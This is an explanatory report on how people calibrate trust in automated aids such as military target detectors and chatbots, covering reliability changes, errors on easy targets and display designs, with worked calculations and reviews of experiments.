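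In the model's terms, the explanations that Dzindolet and colleagues gave may have reduced the weight of failures. If an explanation cut that weight from 3 to 1, trust would eventually settle at 0.90 instead of 0.75 for a 90% reliable aid, and at 0.60 instead of 0.33 for a 60% reliable aid. Trust would rise more for the less reliable aid, which would fit the finding that explanations raised trust whether or not the aid was reliable enough to warrant it.

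### When reliability shifts without notice

Guo and Yang assume that the machine's reliability never changes, but a detector may do worse in fog, over terrain unlike its training images, or against a new type of camouflage. An operator can see fog but may not notice new camouflage. The predictive value of cues also falls when targets become rarer. If trucks in the earlier 1,000-tile example became half as common, predictive value would drop from 27% to 15%.

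Even an ideal observer would need time to notice a change. Suppose she knows that the predictive value is either still the old figure, r₀, or a new one, r, and she learns the truth about every box. Each box then shifts the odds between the two. If the change has happened, the average shift in the logarithm of the odds is

r ln(r/r₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − r₀)]

If she starts with even odds and wants odds of 20 to 1 before concluding that the software has changed, she needs about ln 20, or 3.0, divided by this amount.

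| Change in predictive value | Boxes needed, on average |
|---|---|
| From 90% to 60% | 10 |
| From 60% to 90% | 13 |
| From 90% to 75% | 32 |
| From 75% to 90% | 41 |
| From 60% to 75% | 60 |
| From 90% to 95% | 180 |

A fall in reliability is easier to detect than a rise between the same two levels. Errors are rare when the software is good, so a few extra ones are strong evidence of a change. The evidence for an improvement is mostly a run of correct boxes, which the old software would often have produced too. A real operator needs longer to detect a change than the table suggests, because she doesn't know what the two levels are and often doesn't learn whether a box was right.

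The first experiment in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) used shifts of about this size. People classified vessels with an aid that was right on 36 of the first 40 vessels for one group and 24 of the first 40 for another. The aid was then right on 75% of the remaining 80 for everyone, and nobody told them about the change. By the calculation above, an ideal observer would need 32 vessels to detect the fall from 90%, and 60 vessels, three-quarters of those remaining, to detect the rise from 60%.

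A person who keeps a running count would adapt much more slowly than that. Suppose an operator starts with a count of 9 for successes and 1 for failures, then adds 1 for each success and 3 for each failure. Her trust is the success count divided by the total. After 200 boxes over desert, 95% of them right, it is 0.87. If she moves to a forest where 60% are right, her trust will still be 0.74 after 40 boxes, and it will take about 280 to reach 0.50. A newcomer who started in the forest would be at 0.40 after the same 40 boxes, so the veteran's experience in the desert would make her slower to recognise that the software had become less reliable.

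People may not keep count like this. Instead, each new experience may move trust by a fixed fraction of the gap between what happened and what the person expected. With a fraction of 5%, trust moves halfway to its new level after about 14 boxes, however long she has used the software. The drawback of this rule is that a single false cue would lower trust from 0.95 to about 0.90, even after a thousand correct boxes.

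The counting rule suits a machine whose reliability is constant, while the fixed-fraction rule suits one whose reliability keeps changing. Guo and Yang found that trust stabilizes as the counting rule predicts, and that their model did better than the two older models, which adjust trust linearly. But their drones' reliability stayed constant throughout, so the data do not show how people respond to a change.

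### Getting worse and getting better

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues compared rising and falling reliability in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. In an online experiment, 98 people judged whether images of small squares, each shown for 1.2 seconds, were mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was 51 to 49. An automated aid gave its answer first. For 45 people, the aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% over six blocks of 50 trials, ten percentage points at a time. For the other 53, it rose from 50% to 100%. The experimenters told everyone that the aid's accuracy might vary from place to place, but not how it was changing, and gave no feedback. People rated their trust in the aid every ten trials.

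Trust started high and fell when the aid became less reliable. It also fell when the aid's reliability improved from 50%. In a second experiment, trust rose when another group's aid improved from 70% to 100%. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust recovers poorly after experience with an unreliable aid, and that people should not start using an aid until it is reliable enough.

The running count predicts that trust partly recovers after a bad start, though some damage may well last. With the weights used above, trust would fall to 0.31 after the block at 50% and climb back to 0.51 by the end. But the model assumes that people see every success and failure, and these participants did not. By the agreement formula, someone who is right 60% of the time without the aid would agree with it on about 25 of 50 trials when it was guessing and about 30 when it was perfect, a difference that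 is easy to miss. Someone who is right 80% of the time would go from 25 agreements to 40, which is much easier to notice.

This would also explain the study's finding that the aid's reliability affected trust more when people were more confident in their own ability, if that confidence was justified. It does not explain why trust rose when the aid started at 70%, since that improvement should be even harder to see. Early disappointment probably matters as well. The first experiment also had no group whose aid's reliability stayed constant, so part of the fall in both groups could be a general loss of enthusiasm over 300 tedious trials.

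Feedback would help separate the two explanations. When there are only two possible answers, a person who learns whether her own answer was right also learns whether the aid's was. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation* (2025) uses performance feedback with the same schedule of rising and falling reliability.

Other experiments suggest that people respond to large falls in reliability and miss small changes. In a 2017 study by Yu and colleagues, which Rittenberg and colleagues review, people used a perfect aid for 30 trials and then one that was right 90%, 80% or 70% of the time, in random order, for 30 trials each. Trust declined steadily during the 70% block, but not at 80% or 90%. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) raised or lowered an aid's reliability in five-point steps between 80% and 95%, and found that people's trust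 calibration had little to do with their performance or their detection of the aid's failures. These steps may have been too small for people to notice, since an ideal observer would need about 180 trials to be fairly sure of a rise from 90% to 95%.

Changes in trust do not always change behaviour. Lee and Moray's participants rarely switched between automatic and manual control within a session, even after a failure. By contrast, people in a simulated emergency evacuation chose to follow a robot less often after it had performed poorly, in an experiment by Robinette and colleagues reviewed in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes in a Sequential Binary Task* (2024).

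People may also depend more on an improving aid without reporting more trust in it. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024) raises this possibility because the accuracy of Rittenberg and colleagues' participants appeared to follow the aid's reliability even where their trust did not. But accuracy can rise without any change in behaviour. Someone who copies the aid on half of the trials, and is right on 60% of the rest, will be right on 55% of all trials when the aid is guessing (50% correct) and 80% when it is perfect, even if she never notices that the aid has improved. The follow-up study therefore needed its direct measure of how much people depended on the aid.

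## Losing trust after errors on easy targets

The running count in the previous section gives every failure the same weight, but an operator probably doesn't. She may excuse the software for missing a truck under a camouflage net, because she nearly missed the truck herself, but if it misses one parked on an open road, she may wonder whether it works at all.

### Aids that fail on easy trials

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested whether an aid's errors on easy targets reduce trust more than its errors on difficult ones. People looked for targets with an automated aid, and some trials were easy for them while others were difficult. In the first study, one group's aid missed targets on the easy trials and the other group's aid missed them on the difficult trials. The group whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials.

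On difficult trials, people overruled the aid that missed easy targets more often than they overruled the aid that missed difficult ones, even though the first aid missed no difficult targets.

In the second study, one aid made errors only on difficult trials, while others also made errors on easy trials, either misses or false alarms. All the aids failed on some difficult trials, as a real detector would. Again, errors on easy trials made people trust the aid less and disagree with it more on the difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

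In both studies, people who saw errors on easy targets adopted a lower criterion and performed worse overall. To see how a low criterion can hurt performance, suppose an operator with a d′ of 1.5 looks at 100 places that the software has left unmarked, and 95 of them are empty. If she takes into account that the software left them unmarked, her best criterion is about +2, and she makes about five errors, nearly all of them missed targets. If she ignores the software and keeps her criterion at zero, she misses only one of the five targets but reports about 21 that aren't there. She might accept the extra false reports if a missed target were far worse, but Madhavan and colleagues found that people did worse overall.

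The result for false alarms is harder to explain. Operators who no longer believe the boxes should report fewer targets, which would raise their criterion. If easy false alarms lowered it as easy misses did, operators probably came to doubt the aid in general and looked harder for themselves. That would fit Wiczorek and Meyer's proposal that people are afraid of missing something.

### From one miss to a poor detector

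An operator who distrusts the software after such an error may reason as follows:

1. This truck was easy for me to find.
2. A competent detector finds easy trucks.
3. The software missed it.
4. So the software is a poor detector in general.

The first step, judging that the target was easy, is less certain than it feels. A truck looks obvious once an operator has found it, and cues such as tyre tracks may have led her to it. People also miss targets in plain view, routinely missing 5% to 10% of them in laboratory searches for a clearly visible T among other letters. Experimenters therefore define an easy item by how many people get it right, but an operator has only her own impression.

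The third step can fail too. The detector may have scored the truck just below the threshold, in which case a strict setting caused the miss. Or she may have found something the detector was never meant to look for.

The second step is the main problem, because a task that is easy for people may be hard for a machine. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives an example from language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model trained on text that called Olaf Scholz the ninth Chancellor of Germany could not always say who the ninth Chancellor was, though anyone who had learned that sentence would find the question easy. A target detector works differently, but it also learns from examples, and a truck that is obvious to a person may look unlike any truck in its training images.

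Still, targets that are easier for people are probably easier for detectors too, because distance, haze and camouflage remove information that both need. The closer this relation is, the more a miss on an easy target should lower trust in the detector.

Suppose the operator thinks there is an 80% chance that her detector is good and misses 15% of trucks, and a 20% chance that it is poor and misses 35%. Half of the trucks are easy for her to spot and half are hard. The detector may be more likely to miss the hard trucks, or equally likely to miss either kind.

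| Pattern of misses | Truck missed | Good detector misses | Poor detector misses | Belief that it is good, after one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows human difficulty | Easy | 2% | 20% | 29% |
| Follows human difficulty | Hard | 28% | 50% | 69% |
| Unrelated to human difficulty | Either | 15% | 35% | 63% |

If the detector finds the same targets hard as the operator does, a good detector will almost never miss an easy truck, so one such miss should cut her confidence in it from 80% to 29%. If the detector finds different targets hard, the same miss should cut her confidence only to 63%. An operator who judges such a detector by human standards therefore loses three times as much trust as she should.

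She rarely knows which pattern applies. If she thought the two equally likely before the miss, her belief should fall to 55%. That is much closer to the higher figure because the miss is evidence that different trucks are easy for her and for the detector.

The fourth step also assumes that the detector is equally good or bad at everything. But a detector may miss an easy truck for a reason that applies only to similar trucks and still be excellent at finding the hard ones, which are the ones she needs help with.

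### When an easy miss reveals a real defect

A miss on an easy target is sometimes a valuable warning that the detector is unreliable in the current conditions. If nearly all of its training images show trucks from the side, and the drone climbs until its camera points straight down, the detector may miss one truck after another on open ground that any person would recognise. Dismissing these misses as odd machine errors would be as bad a mistake as switching the software off.

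She can find out fairly quickly whether the detector can handle overhead views. Suppose that before the flight she thinks there is a 5% chance that it can't, in which case it would miss 90% of overhead trucks instead of 10%. After one overhead miss, the chance should rise to 32%, after two to 81%, and after three to 97%. The misses have to be of different trucks, however, because she learns little more from ten frames of the same truck at the same angle than from one.

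What she should do next depends on the likely cause.

| Likely cause of the miss | What she should conclude |
|---|---|
| An unfamiliar viewing angle | Search for trucks seen from that angle herself, and trust the software as before elsewhere |
| A strict threshold | Keep trusting the boxes, but search unmarked ground more carefully everywhere |
| A type of target the detector isn't built to find | Keep searching for that type herself, with no change in trust otherwise |
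| Nothing unusual about the truck or the view | Trust the software's silence somewhat less everywhere |

None of these calls for rejecting more of the boxes on hard targets. In the 2006 studies, distrust led people to reject more of the aid's answers on those targets. A false cue that is easy to spot, such as a box on an empty road, would be a better reason to doubt the boxes.

### Two aids with the same hit rate

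A hypothetical operator working alone finds 98% of easy trucks and 60% of hard ones. She is given 50 of each and one of two aids, each of which finds 75 of the 100 trucks. The easy-miss aid finds 60% of the easy trucks and 90% of the hard ones, while the hard-miss aid finds 90% of the easy trucks and 60% of the hard ones. Neither aid gives false cues, and within each kind of truck her misses are independent of the aid's. She accepts every box the aid draws and searches everything it leaves unmarked.

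| | No aid | Easy-miss aid | Hard-miss aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy trucks the aid boxes | – | 30 | 45 |
| Hard trucks the aid boxes | – | 45 | 30 |
| Easy trucks found by operator and aid together | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Hard trucks found by operator and aid together | 30 | 48 | 42 |
| All trucks found | 79 | 98 | 92 |

She finds six more trucks with the easy-miss aid, because each tends to find the trucks the other misses. If 90 of the 100 trucks were easy, the easy-miss aid would find only 63 of them and the hard-miss aid 87, but she would still find slightly more with the easy-miss aid, 99 trucks rather than 98.

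She may nevertheless prefer the hard-miss aid. Each aid leaves 25 trucks unmarked, but she learns about a miss only when she finds the truck herself. She will notice about 23 of the easy-miss aid's misses, including 20 trucks in plain view, but only about 17 of the hard-miss aid's, including five in plain view.

Some of the easy-miss aid's successes may also look like errors to her. It boxes about 19 trucks that she would not have found alone, compared with 13 for the hard-miss aid. If the box draws her eye to a truck she had overlooked, she will recognise it and be grateful. But if the image is so poor that she still sees only a dark patch after zooming in, and nobody tells her that a truck is there, she may take the box for a false cue. In the worst case she would count 41 errors by the easy-miss aid and 30 by the hard-miss aid, although each made 25.

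Distrust can cancel this advantage. If she accepts every box from the hard-miss aid, the easy-miss aid is better only when she accepts more than about 70% of its boxes on trucks she hadn't found. A buyer who chooses the aid that looks better on paper may find that operators don't use it. If nothing else will persuade them to accept the boxes, it may be worth giving up some accuracy on hard targets to get rid of errors they find absurd.

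If she has time to check only the boxes, she finds 75 trucks with either aid, but with the easy-miss aid she misses 20 easy trucks that she could have found at a glance. The easy-miss aid is therefore a poor choice for a display that shows soldiers only detections, such as the map on the squad leader's device at Fort Irwin.

### Noticing an error and judging by it

Later experiments help separate two reasons why errors on easy targets might damage trust. People may notice these errors more often, or they may draw stronger conclusions from each one.

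*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) used sentences that shoppers had written to describe a laptop or a jacket they wanted. Some were easy to classify ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), some were difficult, and some fitted either product. In the main experiment, participants saw ten sentences of each kind, each labelled as describing a jacket or a laptop. The experimenters had made up the labels to imitate a classifier's output, but did not tell participants who or what had produced them. Participants said whether they agreed with each label and were not told whether they were right. In three groups of 45 people, eight of the 30 labels were wrong (a true accuracy of 73%), and all eight were on one kind of sentence.

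| Errors fell on | Labels people agreed with | Accuracy people estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 86% | 78% |

People estimated the labels' accuracy 12 points lower when the errors fell on easy sentences, though the actual accuracy was the same. The difference in how often they agreed with the labels (middle column) explains this gap. People caught nearly all of the easy errors but missed many of the others, and several said that they agreed with the label when in doubt. Their estimates show no extra penalty for easy errors. The group that saw easy errors estimated the labels' accuracy at two points above its own rate of agreement, while the other two groups' estimates were six and eight points below theirs.

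Differences in which errors people noticed could also explain part of the 2006 results, unless participants were told the correct answer after every trial. The same effect is likely in the field, where an operator notices that the aid missed a target on an open road but never learns that it missed a truck under a camouflage net.

To test the conclusions people draw, experimenters have to make every error equally visible. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, did this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools. They measured difficulty by the share of people who got a problem wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, was right on 82% of the problems and people on 67%. The model's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem.

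The experimenters asked 911 people how likely the model was to solve one problem, showed them whether it had solved another, and asked again about the first. Another 222 people made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person. When a problem was ten points harder for people, participants expected the success rate to be 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for the model, so they applied human difficulty to the model about half as strongly. A failure lowered their expectations more when the problem was easier, and a success raised them more when it was harder.

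It was reasonable for them to expect some relation before they had seen any evidence, and the calculation above shows that this expectation leads to stronger conclusions from failures on easy targets. The expectation was wrong for this particular model.

A second experiment let people learn from experience, using an easy and a hard set of problems marked by colour. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, and the AI solved 66% of each. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, saw the result each time, and then chose one or the other for ten more problems of each type. Giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI would succeed on 72% of problems, compared with 66% for using only the AI and about 50% for using only people.

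After 60 decisions, 55% of participants made the best choice when the AI had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 73% when the experimenters presented it as a neutral "black box". In the first group, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the second. The groups had 59 and 58 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

This AI resembles the easy-miss aid, but people kept using it. Their typical mistake was to use it on the easy problems too, after seeing it do much better than people on the hard ones. People can infer too much from success on hard targets as well as from errors on easy ones. An operator who sees the software find a truck she could barely make out may conclude that it would never miss one on the open road, and stop looking there.

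The clearest evidence of rejection comes from a field experiment in the same paper, with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real cases in which the chatbot had misunderstood a question. All of the answers were equally useless, but some were further from what a sensible person would have said, such as an answer about baby food to a question about car seats. These absurd errors lowered people's beliefs about the chatbot's performance 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and lowered trust 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw absurd errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use the chatbot, or about six and 15 people.

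The newest experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then wrote their own instructions for the tool and bid for the chance to use it, with 50 cents at stake on each diagram.

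More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of five cents. The data make a difference that large unlikely, but they don't rule out one of two or three cents, which was the effect of two more errors. People's ratings of how useful AI was to them fell slightly more after easy errors (one-sided p = 0.036).

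Several features of the experiment may have weakened the effect. People saw every error and then a summary of the results, so the effect could not depend on whether they noticed the errors. The diagrams also appeared in order of complexity, which made the pattern easy to learn. Someone who realised that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less on those and more on the complex ones, and the average bid would barely change. That would be an accurate response, and an operator with the easy-miss aid should adjust in the same way.

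Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people tolerate a machine that fails in unhuman ways as long as they can see where it fails. Their exploratory analysis loosely fits this explanation. After five errors, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less if the errors were on easy tasks, while those who followed AI more closely did not. But the researchers tested many such comparisons, so this result needs to be replicated.

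The studies support a real but variable loss of trust after easy errors. When people aren't told the correct answers, easy errors make a set of answers seem less accurate, because people notice them. When people see every error, easy ones still lower their expectations of the machine more than hard ones do, but whether they then use it less depends on the task and on how clear the pattern of errors is. None of these later experiments used military imagery or asked people to search an image alongside a machine.

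### How long it lasts and how far it spreads

In the running-count model, an easy error can be treated as a failure with a larger weight. Suppose a success adds 1 to the success count, while an ordinary failure adds 2 to the failure count and an easy failure adds 6. An operator who starts with 9 successes and 1 failure has a trust of 0.90. After an ordinary failure, her trust falls to 0.75 and she needs 18 correct boxes to recover. After an easy failure, it falls to 0.56 and she needs 54. The model implies that this loss eventually fades after a single easy error but lasts if easy errors continue. If the software is 90% reliable, her trust settles at 0.60 when all of its errors are easy, compared with 0.82 when they are all ordinary.

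There is little direct evidence on how long the loss of trust lasts. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for data-generating process, the unknown rule behind the data) reports that on the task after an AI recommendation that seemed obviously wrong to them, people revised their belief in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. The paper counts a recommendation as seeming obviously wrong when the person already held an extreme belief, had changed their mind at least once before, and hardly moved when the AI contradicted them.

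Most of this apparent halving of the AI's influence disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between participants, rounds and starting beliefs. The gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 0.7 and was no longer significant (p = 0.18). The raw gap was larger because the definition picks out people who had just ignored the AI, and such people tend to ignore it at other times too. After the adjustment, people still moved slightly less towards the AI's recommendation (p = 0.02). A single error therefore had little effect on the next decision, though a recommendation that only seems wrong may do less harm than one that people learn was wrong.

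When an aid fails, people may change how they use it as well as how much they trust it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had people supervise an automated process with an aid that identified faults, and varied how long the aid worked before it failed. They found that failures affected trust, and people's tendency to follow the aid without checking, more than correct advice did. Some of that change is useful, because an operator who checks more after a failure is less likely to accept the next false cue.

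Distrust can also spread from one kind of target to another. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and don't fully learn its strengths and weaknesses. An operator who reasons this way would take a missed truck as a sign that the software is also bad at finding soldiers.

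Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found that people generalised more narrowly. They collected nearly 19,000 cases in which a person saw how a language model had answered one question and said whether this changed their prediction about another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, it did not. Dreyfuss and Raux reconcile this with their own results by suggesting that people see some abilities as closely linked, such as mathematics and physics, and others as separate, such as mathematics and literature. An operator might likewise extend her distrust of a detector from trucks to tanks but not to ships. That would be sensible if the detector learned trucks and tanks from similar images, but a mistake if it learned tanks from a much better set of images.

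Vafa and colleagues also show that a more capable model can do worse once people decide where to use it. In one example, a model answers every arithmetic question. A second model does too, and also answers multivariable calculus questions, but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve the harder calculus may trust it with all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than she would from the first. When they compared real models, the most capable ones did worse than less capable ones when mistakes mattered a lot, because people became overconfident after a few exchanges.

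Whether distrust also spreads to a different aid is largely untested. An operator should carry over distrust only to the extent that the two aids are alike. If both detectors were trained on the same side-on images of trucks, a miss by the first on a truck seen from overhead is strong evidence that the second would miss it too, even if they come from different manufacturers. If the second was trained on overhead images, the miss is almost no evidence about it. But operators usually know who made their software and what the screen looks like, and seldom know what images it was trained on. A unit that replaces a distrusted detector could therefore regain confidence even though the new detector has the same weakness.

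## Displays, reliability information and training

Designers can keep a distrusted detector and change what the operator sees or knows. They can make its marks less prominent, display its confidence level, direct the operator's attention to neglected areas, disclose its error rates or train the operator on its mistakes. Each remedy targets attentional tunneling, acceptance of false cues or poorly calibrated trust, and reducing one of these problems can worsen another.

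### A box or a glow

A soft highlight, or glow around the target, is meant to reduce tunneling by pointing to the target without holding the operator's attention there. Kneusel and Mozer (2017) found that soft highlights helped people more than hard ones did in searches of still images.

*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* tested the idea in a moving scene. Forty male US soldiers each guarded a virtual reality checkpoint while a man in camouflage walked towards them among civilians. They had to decide from his uniform whether he was a friend or an enemy, then either let him pass or shoot him. Some uniforms had a pure pattern, and others blended the friendly and enemy patterns 65:35 or 51:49. The soldiers also had to report any civilian who appeared at one of four windows, and the software never marked these civilians.

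Each soldier completed 24 trials with yellow boxes, 24 with a yellow glow and 24 with no marks. The software always marked the man in camouflage, but it also marked about a third of the other civilians. Around ten other civilians were in view, so only about one mark in four or five was on the man the soldier had to judge.

The box and the glow gave similar results. Soldiers made about as many friend-or-enemy errors with either design as with no marks, and took about as long to spot the approaching man. With the box, they decided when he was 25 metres away, compared with 27.3 metres with the glow and 27.7 metres with no marks. They decided earlier with the glow than with the box only because the box had delayed them slightly.

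The marks had little chance to help. The man emerged from one of four places beside a central corridor, and soldiers looked at him within a second, with or without a mark. The marks also did not show which side he was on, which was the difficult part of the task. Soldiers misidentified 7% of the pure patterns and 50% of the 51:49 blends, which is no better than guessing.

Tunneling also had little chance to appear. The civilian at the window kept moving slightly, never appeared far out in the soldier's peripheral vision, and turned up on about 80% of trials. Soldiers reported 87.5% of these civilians, including 72% of those they never looked at directly. People tend not to miss targets that appear on most trials. In Nicoll's experiments, the clearest losses came with a threat that people met only once.

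On half the trials, the civilian appeared only while the soldier was looking at the man in camouflage. With the glow, soldiers reported 81% of these civilians, compared with 90% of those whose appearance did not depend on where the soldier was looking. There was no clear difference with the box or with no marks. The result with the glow is contrary to its purpose. The statistical evidence is borderline, but it gives no reason to think that the glow frees attention.

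Frustration was also highest with the glow, averaging 45 on a 100-point scale, compared with 38 with the box and 36 with no marks, although only the difference between the glow and no marks was significant. The experimenters had given the glow a grainy texture to imitate the limited resolution of real headsets, and it may have flickered as the man moved. Several soldiers complained of eye discomfort. A smoother glow might avoid this, so the experiment is stronger evidence against this version than against soft highlighting in general.

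### Showing how sure the machine is

A plain box looks the same whether the detector's score was far above the threshold or just above it. Showing the score, or a grade based on it, should help the operator decide which boxes to check, and is meant to reduce false-cue acceptance and improve calibration.

The possible value of reliability information can be calculated. Suppose the software draws 100 boxes, 80 of which mark trucks, and the operator has a d′ of 1.5. With plain boxes and the best criterion, she makes 85 correct decisions, as in the earlier table on calibration. Now suppose the software colours half the boxes red and half yellow, and 95% of the red boxes and 65% of the yellow ones mark trucks. She can then use a different criterion for each colour.

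| Boxes | Right decisions per 100 | False cues accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All one colour, 80% right | 85 | 11 |
| Red 95% right, yellow 65% right | 87 | 9 |
| Both colours really 80% right, but she believes 95% and 65% | 82 | 13 |

An operator who uses the detector's confidence grades perfectly makes two more correct decisions in 100, while one who believes meaningless grades loses slightly more than that. The grades may help mainly by saving time, because she can glance at the red boxes and concentrate on the yellow ones. But a detector can be very confident about a hay bale that looks like its training images of trucks, and the red box then makes her less likely to check it when she most needs to.

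In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) added a threat estimate to the checkpoint task. Soldiers saw either a bar that filled as the estimate moved towards "enemy" or a row of ten dots above the box on the approaching man. An estimate of 75% filled three-quarters of the bar, or eight dots. The display changed ten times a second, fluctuating while the estimate was uncertain and settling as the man came closer. Researchers call this kind of animation a hypothetical outcome plot, and people without statistical training tend to read it better than error bars.

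The analysis covered 29 soldiers. Neither display clearly reduced errors overall, although Gardony and colleagues had expected both to help and the dots to help most. The effect appeared in one kind of mistake. The table gives the estimated share of "enemy" decisions that were wrong when the uniform showed a pure pattern. In these cases, the soldier would have shot a friend.

| Where the man started | Box only | Box and bar | Box and dots |
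|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres away | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 75 metres away | 18% | 39% | 33% |

The paper gives an interval of 1% to 22% for the 39% figure, which cannot be right because the interval does not contain 39%. The interval is probably the misprint, since 39% agrees with the other comparisons in the same table.

When the display showed only a box, soldiers were less likely to be wrong when they answered "enemy" than when they answered "friend". Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to military training against friendly fire. The caution disappeared for distant men when the soldiers had a threat estimate. The researchers take this as a sign that people trust the software more when they can't see well.

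Wrong decisions to shoot roughly doubled at long range, though the groups were small and the results are imprecise. The timing of the displayed estimate probably made this worse. To encourage quick decisions, the experimenters had added points and a small chance that an enemy would shoot first, and average response time fell from 15.7 seconds in the 2022 experiment to 3.3 seconds. Soldiers who answered quickly therefore saw the estimate while the target was far away, when it was least accurate. A display could withhold the estimate until it has settled, but this would delay it by a few seconds.

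Graded marks have done better against tunneling. Both Gardony papers cite an experiment by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) in which showing a medical aid's confidence as a continuous quantity reduced tunneling. This would make sense if people miss unmarked targets because they have learned to treat unmarked places as empty, since fewer places look completely safe to skip when the marks shade from strong to faint.

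Confidence information may also change how people rely on an aid without making them more accurate. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) gave people a 75% reliable aid that recommended which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Showing the aid's confidence did not improve performance overall, though people used it. When the aid was less confident, they accepted less of its correct advice, rejected more of its wrong advice, took longer and found the work harder. Showing how the aid made its calculations improved accuracy. This fits the earlier argument about calibration, since people can use a confidence figure to judge how far to rely on an aid in general, while its reasoning gives them something to check.

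Where a display puts reliability information can also matter. In *Beyond identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) showed people the reliability of a simulated combat identification aid like the one Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had used. People depended on the aid more appropriately when this information was part of the aid's signal than when it appeared separately. But the correct reliability figure depends on what proportion of the people nearby are friendly, and a display that assumes the wrong proportion will mislead the soldier every time he looks at it.

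More detail also takes up space on the display. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* describes showing uncertainty about recognised targets on a tactical map either in a label or with a dot that gives details when the user hovers over it. The dot leaves more of the map visible, but a busy user may never hover over it. Even information in plain view may go unused. *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, reports that people making simulated shoot-or-don't-shoot decisions did not always consider what the AI supplied.

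### Marking every candidate

If people neglect unmarked places, one remedy is to mark every candidate. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025) tested this in two eye-tracking experiments, with 20 people in the first and 18 analyzed in the second. People looked for a T among 24 letters on a noisy background, and half the images contained one. In some images, a yellow square surrounded every letter. The squares did not indicate which letter was the T, so this remedy targets tunneling and early quitting but does not help people judge what they find.

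People missed fewer of the faintest T's when every letter had a square. The squares made no reliable difference to misses of clearer T's, and in the second experiment they slowed people down on those. Eye movements suggested that the squares helped by getting people to look near the faint letters, which they often never did without squares. The faint T's they still missed with squares were mostly ones they had looked at without recognising.

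The group had earlier tried two simpler ideas, a yellow dot that appeared briefly at random positions and a window that moved over the image in a spiral, but neither reduced misses. Apparently, encouraging people to look around was not enough, and they needed to know where the objects were.

In the experiments, the computer had placed every letter itself, so it had all their locations. Over real ground, the software would have to find the candidates itself, which means running the detector with a very lenient threshold. The detector in the 1,000-tile example cued 18 of 20 trucks and 49 empty tiles. To cue 99% of the trucks, it would have to cue about 270 empty tiles. At 0.29 seconds each, the operator would need almost 80 seconds to inspect them. The yellow squares helped when targets were faint, but a truck under a camouflage net would still be among the last to get a box.

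Marking only the most relevant items can also work better than marking everything. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) reviews a study by Frame and colleagues (2022) that compared two aids for military intelligence images. One highlighted every person and vehicle, and the other highlighted only the most relevant items, including easily overlooked ones such as gas canisters. People identified the important elements better with the selective aid, but that aid already had the right answers. When the software might be wrong about what matters, marking all the candidates makes the operator less dependent on its judgment.

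### Following the operator's eyes

Jei and colleagues used an eye tracker to decide when to alert a commander. Twenty-five participants, most of them student officers, commanded a simulated mission in which three drones protected a convoy. If something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, and the commander did not look at the relevant part of the display within three seconds, the system showed a warning message or a flashing box. If the commander looked there in time, it showed nothing. This should reduce tunneling without adding clutter for people who are already paying attention.

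Each person completed one session with the alerts and one without. The score combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late strikes reported. People scored higher with the alerts overall (p = 0.013), but the gain was clear only for those who started without them. Those who started with the alerts scored about the same in both sessions.

Jei and colleagues suspect that practice explains part of this pattern. A practice effect about as large as the effect of the alerts would produce it, because the two would add up when the alerts came second and cancel out when they came first. The average over both orders would then still be a fair estimate of the alerts' effect, unless people who started with the alerts learned something from them that also helped in their second session. Jei and colleagues recommend a comparison between separate groups, which would settle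 this.

Oddly, 88% of participants said they had not noticed the cues, although some described acting on the messages. The alerts may have been pleasantly unobtrusive, as the researchers conclude, or they may have had less effect than the scores suggest.

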